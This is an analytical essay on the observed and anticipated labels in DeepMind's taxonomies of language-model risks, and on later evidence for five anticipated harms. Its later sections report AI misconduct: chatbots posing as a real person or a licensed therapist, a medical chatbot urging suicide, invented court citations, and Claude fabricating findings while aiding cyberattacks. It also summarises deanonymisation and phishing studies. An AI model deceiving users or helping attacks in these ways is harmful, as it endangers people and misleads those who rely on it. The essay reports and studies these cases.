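# Observed and anticipated harms in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of language model risks

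## The two papers and what they mean by observed and anticipated

A language model is trained to assign probabilities to sequences of text, and people use those probabilities to generate new text. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, the AI laboratory DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which describes 21 risks in six risk areas. Six months later the same 23 authors published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It also gives the total as 21, though it merges some of the original risks and splits or renames others.

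A harm here is damage to a person, a group or the environment, and a risk is the possibility of such damage. Both versions of the taxonomy label every risk as either observed or anticipated. Roughly, a risk is observed if somebody had found evidence of it, and anticipated if nobody had but the authors thought it likely enough to include. However, the two versions define the labels differently, and "anticipated" is easy to misread. The taxonomy has been influential. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks, took the 2022 version as its starting framework and recorded each risk's label.

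### Origin and scope

The authors began the report in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021. DeepMind released it on 8 December 2021 with two technical papers, one on its language model Gopher and one on a model design that looks up passages of text to improve its predictions. In the company's announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) presented the taxonomy as a foundation for experts and the public to build a shared view of the risks.

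Weidinger and colleagues described a two-step method in the 2022 paper. They first held horizon-scanning workshops and discussions among researchers at DeepMind. Horizon scanning comes from futures studies; *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* defines it as the structured identification of weak signals, trends and the like, so that people can anticipate developments. The workshops were meant to collect risks that people had already seen in work with language models (observed) and to think of risks that had not yet appeared (anticipated). The authors then reviewed literature ranging from gender studies and political science to safety benchmarks and news articles, to understand each risk better and find any they had missed.

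The exercise is based on responsible innovation, a framework that Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) developed partly through work with a geoengineering project. One of its four dimensions is anticipation, which means that innovators should look for a technology's possible harms while they can still change the technology.

The method is limited because the workshops drew on a single company's researchers. All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, though three also had university affiliations. They wrote that the taxonomy would need more expertise and perspectives. "Not yet observed" therefore means roughly that, when they wrote, this group knew of no instances of the harm and had found none in what they read.

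The authors covered harm from operating a language model but left out harm from making one, such as the working conditions of data annotators or the energy that training consumes. They also excluded models that combine language with vision or robotics, and risks specific to one application, except those of general conversational agents, which are systems that talk with users. They did not weigh the risks against the benefits.

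### The six risk areas

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words or characters, and computes the probability of the whole sequence as a product. Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to give sequences in the training text a high probability. A program then generates text by sampling from the resulting probabilities. Neither step checks whether a sentence is true or whether anyone would want it made public.

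For each risk area Weidinger and colleagues named one mechanism by which harm comes about.

| Risk area (2022 name) | Mechanism | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model accurately reflects unjust, toxic or oppressive speech in its training text | Stereotypes about a religion |
| Information hazards | The model leaks sensitive information or infers it correctly | Disclosure of a private phone number |
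| Misinformation harms | The model puts out false, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality information | Wrong advice on a medicine |
| Malicious uses | People use the model intentionally to cause harm | Cheap disinformation |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Direct interaction with a powerful conversational agent deceives people or makes them vulnerable | Misplaced trust in a human-like agent |
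| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Widely used applications of the model benefit some groups and harm others | Worse jobs in customer service |

The first area in the 2021 report is called "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" and the last is called "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms". The mechanisms are nearly the same in the two papers.

In the first and third areas, the harm comes from the model predicting likely text, as it was trained to do. In a 2021 example from Weidinger and colleagues, a model whose training text contains "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a reasonably high probability to "Leila owns a cat", even if both original sentences are true and the new one is false. The mechanism for the sixth area fits less well, because an uneven spread of benefits does not explain why running a model uses electricity and water. In the body of the 2022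 paper, Weidinger and colleagues treat the demand for energy as a separate cause.

The risk areas also differ in what it takes to see a risk. A researcher with access to a model can prompt it to produce output that is biased or false, or that leaks information. A fraud needs a fraudster and a victim, and a change in job quality needs employers who have adopted the technology. Which risks count as observed therefore depends heavily on whether a researcher's test results are enough.

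### Two definitions

In the 2021 report, a risk counts as observed if people have already seen it, and as anticipated if "further work is needed to indicate real-world manifestations" of it. In the 2022 paper, observed risks "have already been evidenced in" language models, while anticipated risks "have not yet been observed but are considered sufficiently likely to merit attention".

The 2021 test is stricter because it requires evidence of the risk from outside the laboratory. For privacy risks, Weidinger and colleagues cited evidence from both a language model and the real world in 2021. The first came from an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues drew samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were word-for-word copies of training text, some of which contained personal information. This would satisfy the 2022 definition. The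 real-world evidence was the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. This led to a class-action lawsuit against its maker. Often only evidence from a model exists. For example, researchers found that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases, but they did not show that this had harmed anyone.

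The 2021 paper mentions the real world only in the half of its definition that concerns anticipated risks. Its standard sentence under each observed risk calls the risk "well-documented" without saying where the documentation should come from. The 2022 definition is narrower in one respect because it requires evidence from language models. Read strictly, it would exclude a case involving an older voice assistant.

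Weidinger and colleagues gave the labels a practical use. Under every observed risk in the 2021 report, they wrote that the problem needs a mitigation strategy and tools to test the model against benchmarks of "acceptability". Under every anticipated risk, they asked for further analysis to establish "the likelihood and circumstances under which this is a significant concern". A developer could therefore take "observed" to mean that a problem needs measuring and fixing, and "anticipated" to mean that it needs more study. Apart from that sentence, entries with either label look much alike, with a discussion of the problem and usually some examples.

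The 2022 paper gives observed risks more space than anticipated ones. "Observed" is the default label, and each observed risk has a passage on evidence and another on mitigation. Anticipated risks come at the end of their area, in a paragraph or two each, at a "coarser level of detail". This was a sensible place to cut, since a conference paper has to be short, but it leaves a reader worried about fraud with only the general advice for malicious uses, which is to release access to models responsibly and monitor how people use them.

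Weidinger and colleagues expected more of the anticipated risks to become observed ones over time. They set no date for this, and no condition under which they would remove an anticipated risk that never appeared.

### What "anticipated" does not mean

It would be natural to take "anticipated" as "expected once models are far more capable". The authors ruled this reading out. In the 2021 report they excluded risks that they expected to depend on capabilities "several years in the future", for example because those capabilities lay several step changes beyond the best models of the day. They also excluded risks that depend on superintelligence, that is, on AI far beyond human ability. In the 2022 paper they confined themselves to risks "appearing in current state of the art LMs" and referred readers elsewhere for the rest. (That phrase sits oddly with a category of risks that nobody had yet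 seen. Presumably they meant risks that current models could already pose.)

According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, the anticipated risks are based on assessments of other language technologies. Researchers had used other software to predict people's political orientation, age and addiction relapses from their tweets, and Weidinger and colleagues reasoned that a language model might do the same with whatever a user types into it. Studies of customer-service chatbots, most of which did not yet run on language models, had found that people tolerated more intrusiveness from a chatbot they considered helpful. For effects on jobs, the comparison is with industrial robots in factories and warehouses rather than with a language technology. These cases mainly lacked a record of a language model in the same role, and the risks did not depend on a much better model.

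Some entries rely on models becoming more capable. In the 2021 report, the authors wrote that code from language models still needed human correction, but that future tools might need less of it and could then help to produce malware. They thought that models might one day piece together a military strategy or a business secret from scattered data. They also expected language models to bring a "step-change" in what conversational agents could do. The authors therefore excluded only risks that were several step changes away, and they drew that line by judgement.

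In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues changed how they appealed to capability. They no longer argued from scale in the entry on code, and relied largely on a suggestion by the makers of Copilot, a programming assistant based on GPT-3, that such tools may make it cheaper to develop malware that changes its features to escape detection. They also moved the remark about military secrets into the evidence for an observed risk, the leaking of sensitive information. Capability matters to observed risks too. Misinformation is classed as observed in both papers, and in 2021 they argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it.

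The labels also don't match the division between near-term and long-term issues that was common in AI ethics. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) breaks that division into four dimensions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off the impacts are, how certain the issue is, and how extreme the impacts are. Observed and anticipated risks are close on the first dimension because Weidinger and colleagues considered only existing models and their near successors. On the second, an observed risk can have more distant impacts than an anticipated one. For example, one observed risk is that a model fixes the social norms of the period its training text comes from, which could hold back social change for a long time, whereas a personalised scam, an anticipated risk, can do its damage within hours.

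Of the four dimensions, certainty is the closest to the distinction between "observed" and "anticipated". But Prunkl and Whittlestone use certainty to mean how well people understand an issue, and people can understand a scam well before anyone has observed a language model being used for it. Neither label's definition depends on the fourth dimension, extremity.

The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with its severity. Weidinger and colleagues scored neither. In 2022 they required listed risks to be "sufficiently likely", but attached no number to that minimum. An observed risk may occur rarely, as with the 0.1% of copied samples, and an "anticipated" entry may include an outcome they thought improbable. For example, they judged the risk of widespread unemployment in the short to medium term to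 be relatively low, and saw a greater danger in rising income inequality. A company that dealt with all the observed risks first would be following the evidence available in 2021 or 2022, and would not necessarily be dealing with the most dangerous risks first.

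## How each risk was labelled, and on what evidence

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues labelled 11 risks as observed and 10 as anticipated. The abstract of their 2022 paper again gives 21 risks, but only 20 appear under its headings, 10 with each label. In regrouping the risks, they cut the information hazards and the misinformation harms from three to two each and split one interaction harm in two. They probably carried over the total of 21 from 2021.

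| Risk area | Risk (names shortened) | Label in 2021 | Label in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Observed |
| | Exclusionary norms | Observed | Observed |
| | Toxic language (2022: hate speech and offensive language) | Observed | Observed |
| | Lower performance for some languages and groups | Observed | Observed |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Observed | Observed |
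| | Inferring private information | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Leaking or inferring sensitive information | Anticipated | No separate entry: leaking observed, inferring anticipated |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | Observed | Observed |
| | Material harm from poor information, e.g. in medicine or law | Observed | Observed |
| | Leading users to unethical or illegal actions | Observed | No separate entry: part of the row above |
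| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | **Observed** |
| | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Code for cyber attacks | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on human-like systems | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Exploiting users' trust | Anticipated | Two entries, both anticipated |
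| | Stereotypes through an agent's implied gender or ethnicity | Observed | Observed |
| Environmental and socioeconomic | Environmental harm from operating models | Observed | Observed |
| | Inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Undermining creative economies | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| | Unequal access to benefits | Observed | **Anticipated** |

In the 2021 paper, all seven risks in the discrimination and misinformation areas were labelled "observed", and all four malicious uses were labelled "anticipated". The other three areas included both labels.

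### What changed between the versions

The authors gave no reasons for changing any label, so a reader has to compare the evidence in the two versions.

The evidence on disinformation hardly changed between 2021 and 2022. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues described a college student who used GPT-3 to write a blog post with little or no editing. The post reached first place on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, and few readers noticed that a language model had written it. They also cited Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had found that people mistook machine-written fake news for human work. In 2022, they cited both again as evidence for an observed risk, along with a report by Ben Buchanan and colleagues that the 2021 version had also cited. The only clear addition was a December 2021 paper by Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov on using language models for propaganda,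 which appears only in an overview table.

The definition of "observed" did change, which probably explains the new label. The 2021 definition required signs of a risk in the real world. Weidinger and colleagues labelled disinformation as anticipated, although they wrote that the risk of false majority opinions had "already manifested" in 2017, when automated submissions swamped a US government consultation on net neutrality. But those submissions came from simpler bots, and there was no real campaign that used a large language model. The 2022 definition requires only evidence in language models, and the student's blog post meets that standard.

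The evidence is still thin for the risk as named, that disinformation becomes cheaper and more effective. Nobody had compared the cost of a campaign using GPT-3 with the cost of hiring writers. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that some researchers expected human writers to remain cheaper, and they concluded only that language models "may reduce the cost", which is a weaker claim than the label makes.

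In their 2021 entry on unequal access to benefits, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that people without good internet connections, hardware or skills would gain less from language models, and that developers would find it easier to build products for groups whose language the models handled well. Their figures and examples came mostly from technology in general. In 2022 they kept the reasoning but changed the label to anticipated. The new label suited the economic consequences better, because no one had shown that unequal access to language models made anybody poorer. However, the unequal access itself could already be observed. In both versions they state that only a few research groups and developers could work with the models directly, and they list weaker performance outside English and Mandarin Chinese as an observed risk.

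The change to sensitive information has the best support. In 2021 the evidence was that GPT-2's training data included online discussions of code, which might describe unfixed security gaps that a model could in principle repeat. By 2022 the authors had a report that Copilot, the programming assistant, had leaked working API keys, which programs use like passwords to reach online services. They therefore grouped leaks of sensitive information with the observed privacy risk. They had no comparable case of a language model inferring a secret, and they kept that risk labelled as anticipated.

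The 2021 entry on sensitive information also covered answers that are true but dangerous, such as a correct reply to a user who asks for the most reliable way to commit suicide. The 2022 paper has no such example, and its misinformation entries cover only false or poor information, so this kind of harm was lost in the regrouping. In less important changes, the risk of leading users to unethical acts became part of the entry on material harm, and the entry on exploiting trust was split into one about obtaining private information and one about nudging, deception and manipulation. The 2022 heading on malicious code no longer mentions weapons.

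### Four levels of evidence

Neither version ranks its evidence. A simple scale with four levels makes the observed risks easier to compare:

1. **Shown in a test.** Researchers have made a model produce the output in question, or measured it under controlled conditions.
2. **Seen in real use.** The problem has occurred in a product or operation outside a study.
3. **Harm to someone documented.** There is a record that a particular person or group suffered damage.
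4. **Effect on a population measured.** Somebody has estimated how much harm occurs across many people.

The levels describe how much people know about a harm, not how severe it is, so a harm that researchers have shown only in a test may be worse than one they have measured across a country.

The evidence for most of the observed risks comes from tests. For example, Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 repeated phone numbers and email addresses without any malicious prompting, and that larger models memorised more. The details were already public on the web, and Weidinger and colleagues named nobody who was harmed when GPT-2 repeated them. The experiment still shows that a model can memorise and repeat personal details, which is most of what a developer needs to know about a privacy risk.

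The gap between the test and the harm is much wider for the medical chatbot. Medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". Weidinger and colleagues used this as evidence for a risk whose name includes "causing material harm", alongside a hypothetical driver who follows wrong advice on traffic law abroad. Their evidence for unethical advice came from tests of whether models could tell ethical from unethical actions. In one of these, which the 2021 version describes, GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of what someone had done. A model that fails this test may well give bad advice, but no one in the test asked for advice or acted on it.

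The evidence for exclusionary norms is even less direct. The main example of the risk is a model that defines a family as a married man and woman with children. The evidence in the 2022 paper is that GPT-3 often gives a common answer where a rare one is correct, such as "America" instead of a town in Namibia. Such factual errors only suggest that a model might leave out unusual families.

Lee Luda is the strongest case in the 2021 version, because people were already using the chatbot when the problem came to light. Kim (2021) reported in the Korea Times that the personal details it gave out belonged to people who had used another app from the same company, Scatter Lab. The company denied leaking anything that could identify a person and said it had deleted all numbers beforehand, according to Asia Business Daily's *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed*. But South Korea's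 privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without trying to delete or encrypt their names, phone numbers and addresses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. It also found that files the company had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub contained 1,431 messages revealing 22 first names and 34 locations. The regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, or about $92,900.

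If a violation of someone's right to privacy counts as harm, as it does in both versions of the taxonomy, the Lee Luda case is a documented harm. (In June 2025 a court also awarded damages of up to 400,000 won per plaintiff for the use of data without consent, a ruling under appeal according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.) But it is doubtful whether a language model caused the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that Scatter Lab stored 100 million real messages from women in their twenties and programmed the chatbot to choose its replies from them. An address in a reply could therefore have come straight from a stored message, without the model having memorised anything. The 2022 paper no longer mentions Lee Luda, perhaps because Weidinger and colleagues noticed this problem or just needed the space. This removed the only documented harm from the privacy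 entry, which now includes the Copilot report, concerning a product in use but no known victim.

Gendered voice assistants raise the same difficulty more clearly. Gilhwan Hwang and colleagues studied five commercial assistants in South Korea and found that all five had female voices, called themselves beautiful and suggested subordination to the user. This evidence comes from real use, but most such tools did not run on language models, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged, so the case fits the 2022 definition poorly. The scholars they cited argued that such designs reinforce the idea of women as tools, but did not measure whether users came to think so.

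Environmental harm has been quantified, but mostly for training, which the taxonomy leaves out. The best figures in the 2022 paper are 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for Gopher, comparable to about 300 passengers flying from London to New York and back, and 552 tonnes for GPT-3. The paper also cites statements by Amazon that running models accounts for 90% of demand for machine learning in its cloud, and by Nvidia that it accounts for 80–90% of the total workload. These shares cover machine learning of every kind, and Weidinger and colleagues noted that the energy used per prompt was unknown. Running a language model clearly uses electricity, so "observed" is fair in a weak sense, but the size of the harm was as uncertain as for several anticipated risks.

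None of the evidence comes from measuring effects on a population, which is unsurprising because few people had used language models by 2022.

### Similar evidence, different labels

Some risks labelled anticipated had similar evidence. Weidinger and colleagues cited stories written with GPT-3 in the style of Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett to suggest that imitating an artist's style was possible. (They named the model as GPT-2, but the post they cited is about GPT-3.) They still labelled the risk to creative economies as anticipated. When a GPT-3 blog post showed that writing plausible fake news was possible, they labelled that risk as observed. The blog post did mislead readers, whereas no author was known to have lost a sale because of the imitations, and this could justify the different labels. But by that reasoning the medical chatbot, which misled no patient, should count as anticipated.

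The labels for the interaction harms are harder to defend. Weidinger and colleagues label the risk of exploiting users' trust as anticipated and the risk of gender stereotypes as observed, though the evidence for both comes largely from older technology. Yet Carolin Ischen and colleagues had found in 2019 that people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. That experiment measured how users behaved, which the study of Korean voice assistants did not.

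The overview table at the end of the 2022 paper adds to the confusion because its column for evidence of each risk in large-scale language models has references for three risks that the text calls anticipated: exploiting users, cybersecurity and unequally distributed benefits. The cybersecurity reference, which is in the row for interaction harms, apparently by mistake, is to the paper in which Copilot's makers raised the possibility of cheaper malware. The work cited for exploiting users includes Ischen's experiment, which predates GPT-3. A similar table in the 2021 version has references for every anticipated risk except inequality and job quality. In both tables, "evidence" seems to include any work that makes a risk plausible, which is a much lower standard than the one in the definitions.

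### The case for two labels

Weidinger and colleagues did not spell out an argument for sorting risks in this way, but their different instructions for observed and anticipated risks suggest one:

1. The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others.
2. The right response to a risk depends on the evidence for it. Developers can measure and reduce a failure that a model already shows, but for a risk that rests on analogy, somebody must first find out whether and when it occurs.
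3. The labels show which risks have the stronger evidence.
4. Developers should therefore respond differently to observed and anticipated risks.

The evidence differs between risks. Any researcher with access to GPT-3 could reproduce its bias, while the prediction of worse jobs in customer service was extrapolated from warehouses. The response to a risk should depend partly on the evidence, but some precautions make sense before anyone has seen the harm, especially if they are easy to take or the harm would be severe. Weidinger and colleagues accepted this in practice when they recommended limiting and monitoring access to guard against malicious uses in general, most of which they had labelled as anticipated.

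The weak point is the claim that the labels track the evidence. The inconsistencies above are part of the problem, and a careful editor could fix those. A deeper objection is that a risk may be unobserved because nobody has measured it. Missing evidence tells us something only if people have looked in a way that would probably have found the harm. Suppose that p is the probability that a risk is real before anyone looks, and d is the probability that the research done so far would have revealed it if it were. If research never gives a false alarm, the probability that the risk is real after nobody has found it is

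p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a harm is already occurring. If the research was thorough enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the harm, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9%. If there was hardly any research and the chance of detection was only 10%, the probability falls to about 47%. The risk would be labelled "anticipated" in both cases.

Whether a risk was labelled observed or anticipated depended partly on whether researchers had the tools and access to study it. Weidinger and colleagues partly conceded this in 2022, when they wrote that several of the risks had not been analysed in language models, in part because "appropriate tools are not readily available". In 2021 they had written that research on how people interact with powerful conversational agents was sparse, partly because few researchers in that field had access to them. Such research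 would reveal overreliance and the exploitation of trust, both of which are labelled anticipated. Stereotyping, an observed risk, already had several benchmarks, including one that tested models in six languages. This pattern could reinforce itself, because the 2021 instruction to build tools for testing models applies only to observed risks, which were more likely to have some already.

A defender of the labels can reply that calling a risk "anticipated" did not dismiss it, since the taxonomy excludes no risk for lack of evidence. Weidinger and colleagues put anticipated risks in the same six areas as observed ones and called for further study of them, which is what an unmeasured risk needs. They also called for methods beyond benchmarks, such as research with users and ethnography (the close study of people in their own surroundings).

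The "anticipated" label doesn't help a developer decide what to work on first, because it doesn't distinguish harms that researchers had looked for and not found from harms they had never looked for, and the two call for different plans. A note beside each anticipated risk on whether a suitable test existed, and whether anyone had run it, would have solved most of this with little extra work.

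## What became of five anticipated risks

In both versions of their taxonomy, Weidinger and colleagues labelled these five risks as anticipated: language models would infer private traits, help fraudsters, write code for cyber attacks, lead people to trust them too much by seeming human, and make jobs scarcer or worse. By December 2026 there was evidence on all five, and for most this included evidence of damage to particular people or organisations. But showing how much harm a language model added has proved much harder than showing that someone used one harmfully.

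### Inferring private traits

The traits Weidinger and colleagues had in mind included race, sexual orientation, income and religion. They added that wrong guesses could also do harm, because an employer or a surveillance agency might act on them.

The first thorough test came in October 2023 with *Beyond Memorization*, in which Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models real Reddit posts and asked them to guess attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Anonymising the posts beforehand did not prevent correct guesses.

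By 2026 researchers had moved from guessing people's traits to identifying them by name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 Hacker News users whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised what each user had posted, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent, a language model that can search the web and work through several steps on its own. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and nearly always gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

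In a second test, the agent worked on 33 interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. It identified nine scientists correctly and got two wrong, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be sure of them.

The same team also compared language models with an older matching technique. When they allowed only 1% of guesses to be wrong, the older technique linked 0.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, and their language-model method linked 45.1%. Searching for similar profiles accounted for little of this (4.4%), and most of the gain came from having a model reason about a shortlist of candidates.

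These numbers probably overstate the danger to careful people. Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not try to unmask truly pseudonymous Hacker News users. They also pointed out that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, though doing so now costs less.

This evidence reaches only the first level of the four-level scale, shown in a test. I expect this understates what is happening. A stalker or an employer who used such a tool would have no reason to say so, and the victim might never find out, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence that nobody has been harmed.

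### Fraud and scams

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to make scam messages more persuasive and personalised, and to automate the conversation after a victim replied, which most scammers still needed a person to do. They also mentioned models that imitate a relative's or colleague's writing. They did not expect models to make scam emails cheaper to send, because sending one was already almost free in 2021.

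In August 2023 the security company Sophos described an early case, a romance and investment scam in which the target received a message in which the sender claimed to be a language model without feelings. The scammer had evidently pasted in a chatbot's reply without reading it.

A later test supported the prediction about personalised messages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 participants. Of those who received a message that a model had researched and written by itself, 54% clicked on the link. The rate was the same for messages from human experts and 12% for generic ones. Clicking on a link does not necessarily mean losing money.

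The best official figures on losses are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. For three types of crime, the table compares the complaints that mentioned AI with all complaints of that type.

| Crime type | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All losses | Share |
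|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |

Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, is perhaps the closest match to the impersonation that the taxonomy described, but AI appears in only 135 of 24,768 such complaints. Investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses. In this category, the FBI describes thousands of different conversations held at once, as the 2021 report expected, and also techniques outside the report's scope, such as faked videos and voices of celebrities. The FBI also counted more than $5 million in losses to scams about a loved one in distress, a category that includes the use of cloned voices.

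These figures could be too high or too low. Victims can report AI only if they noticed or suspected it, and a well-written email gives no sign of whether AI wrote it. The gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion may largely be fraud that involved no AI, so it doesn't support the FBI's conclusion that many victims don't realise AI was involved. A complaint that mentions AI also doesn't show that the fraud would have failed without it. The FBI has no comparable AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine.

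Fraud therefore reaches the third level, documented harm to someone. The FBI's total covers losses in cases where people mentioned AI, whether or not AI caused the losses, so it is not a fourth-level figure.

### Code for cyber attacks

Weidinger and colleagues thought that programming tools might make malware easier and cheaper to produce. People began trying to make malware with ChatGPT almost as soon as it appeared. In January 2023 the security company Check Point described posts on criminal forums by users who said they had made malicious tools with ChatGPT's help. One called the result his first ever script. In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man of creating malware with the help of generative AI, although no damage was reported.

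Since then, models have become far better at breaking into systems in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows what the models can do against a hardened but undefended network, but provides little evidence of how often criminals succeed against a company whose staff are monitoring its network.

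The main evidence of real victims comes from the AI companies. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to extort them, sometimes for more than $500,000. Anthropic also described a seller of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) who seemed unable to build it without Claude. This is very close to what the taxonomy anticipated.

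In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The attackers got into a few of the targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, which slowed the attackers down.

If we accept Anthropic's account, this is third-level evidence. Only Anthropic has records of what its users typed, and it did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot easily check the account. Victims' own reports add little, because victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the code that locked their files. In the FBI's figures for 2025, only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none of those 16 reported losses. We therefore don't know whether language models have made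 attacks more frequent or more costly overall.

### Overreliance on human-like agents

Weidinger and colleagues argued that people who find a conversational agent human-like will overestimate its competence or empathy and then rely on it where this is unsafe. They noted that this can happen even when users don't believe the agent is a person. In their invented example, an anxious user asks for a therapist and gets a chatbot that claims to be fully qualified.

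#### Individual cases

The earliest solid court record of overreliance dates from June 2023, when a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and had believed its answer that it was. The incident supports only the second step of the argument. The lawyer told the court that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of super search engine, so he doesn't appear to have trusted it for being humanlike.

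A lawsuit from October 2024 is much closer to the invented example. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to her complaint, he had become emotionally dependent on its chatbots, which had presented themselves as a real person and as a licensed psychotherapist. The judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to his death. Several other families have brought similar suits, including one against OpenAI in August 2025. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and nobody can tell from a conversation log, even an undisputed one, what would have happened without the chatbot.

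#### Studies of users

Controlled studies give a less dramatic picture. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may use chatbots more. The researchers did control the type of interface, and those results were mixed. Voice at first seemed to be associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. That is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more human-like agents do more harm.

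Bean and colleagues studied medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and had some of them consult one of three chatbots. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. The people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Participants often gave the model too little information or left out correct suggestions it had made. So at least part of the problem in this study was that people relied on the models too little. The chatbots were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary information from users.

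In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. The estimate counts people whose conversations fit a pattern, and some of them may be no worse off. The New York case is enough to place overreliance at the third level, but the causal evidence for emotional harm is weaker than the publicity suggests.

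### Effects on jobs

Weidinger and colleagues made their most specific forecast about employment. They expected language models to displace some workers but not to cause widespread unemployment in the short to medium term. They worried more that few of the new jobs would pay well and many would pay poorly, and that people working alongside language models would face duller work at a faster pace.

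One of the first measurements came from the freelance marketplace Upwork. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the occupations most exposed to it got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less per month. Clients can easily stop hiring freelancers, so it made sense to look there first, but the results are weak evidence about ordinary employees.

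Counts of layoffs caused by AI often rely on companies' own statements. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include layoffs that would have happened anyway, since chief executives may prefer to talk about AI rather than weak sales. I doubt that such counts are a good measure of automation because the monthly figures vary so much. Another count, by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, while businesses' use of AI was still growing.

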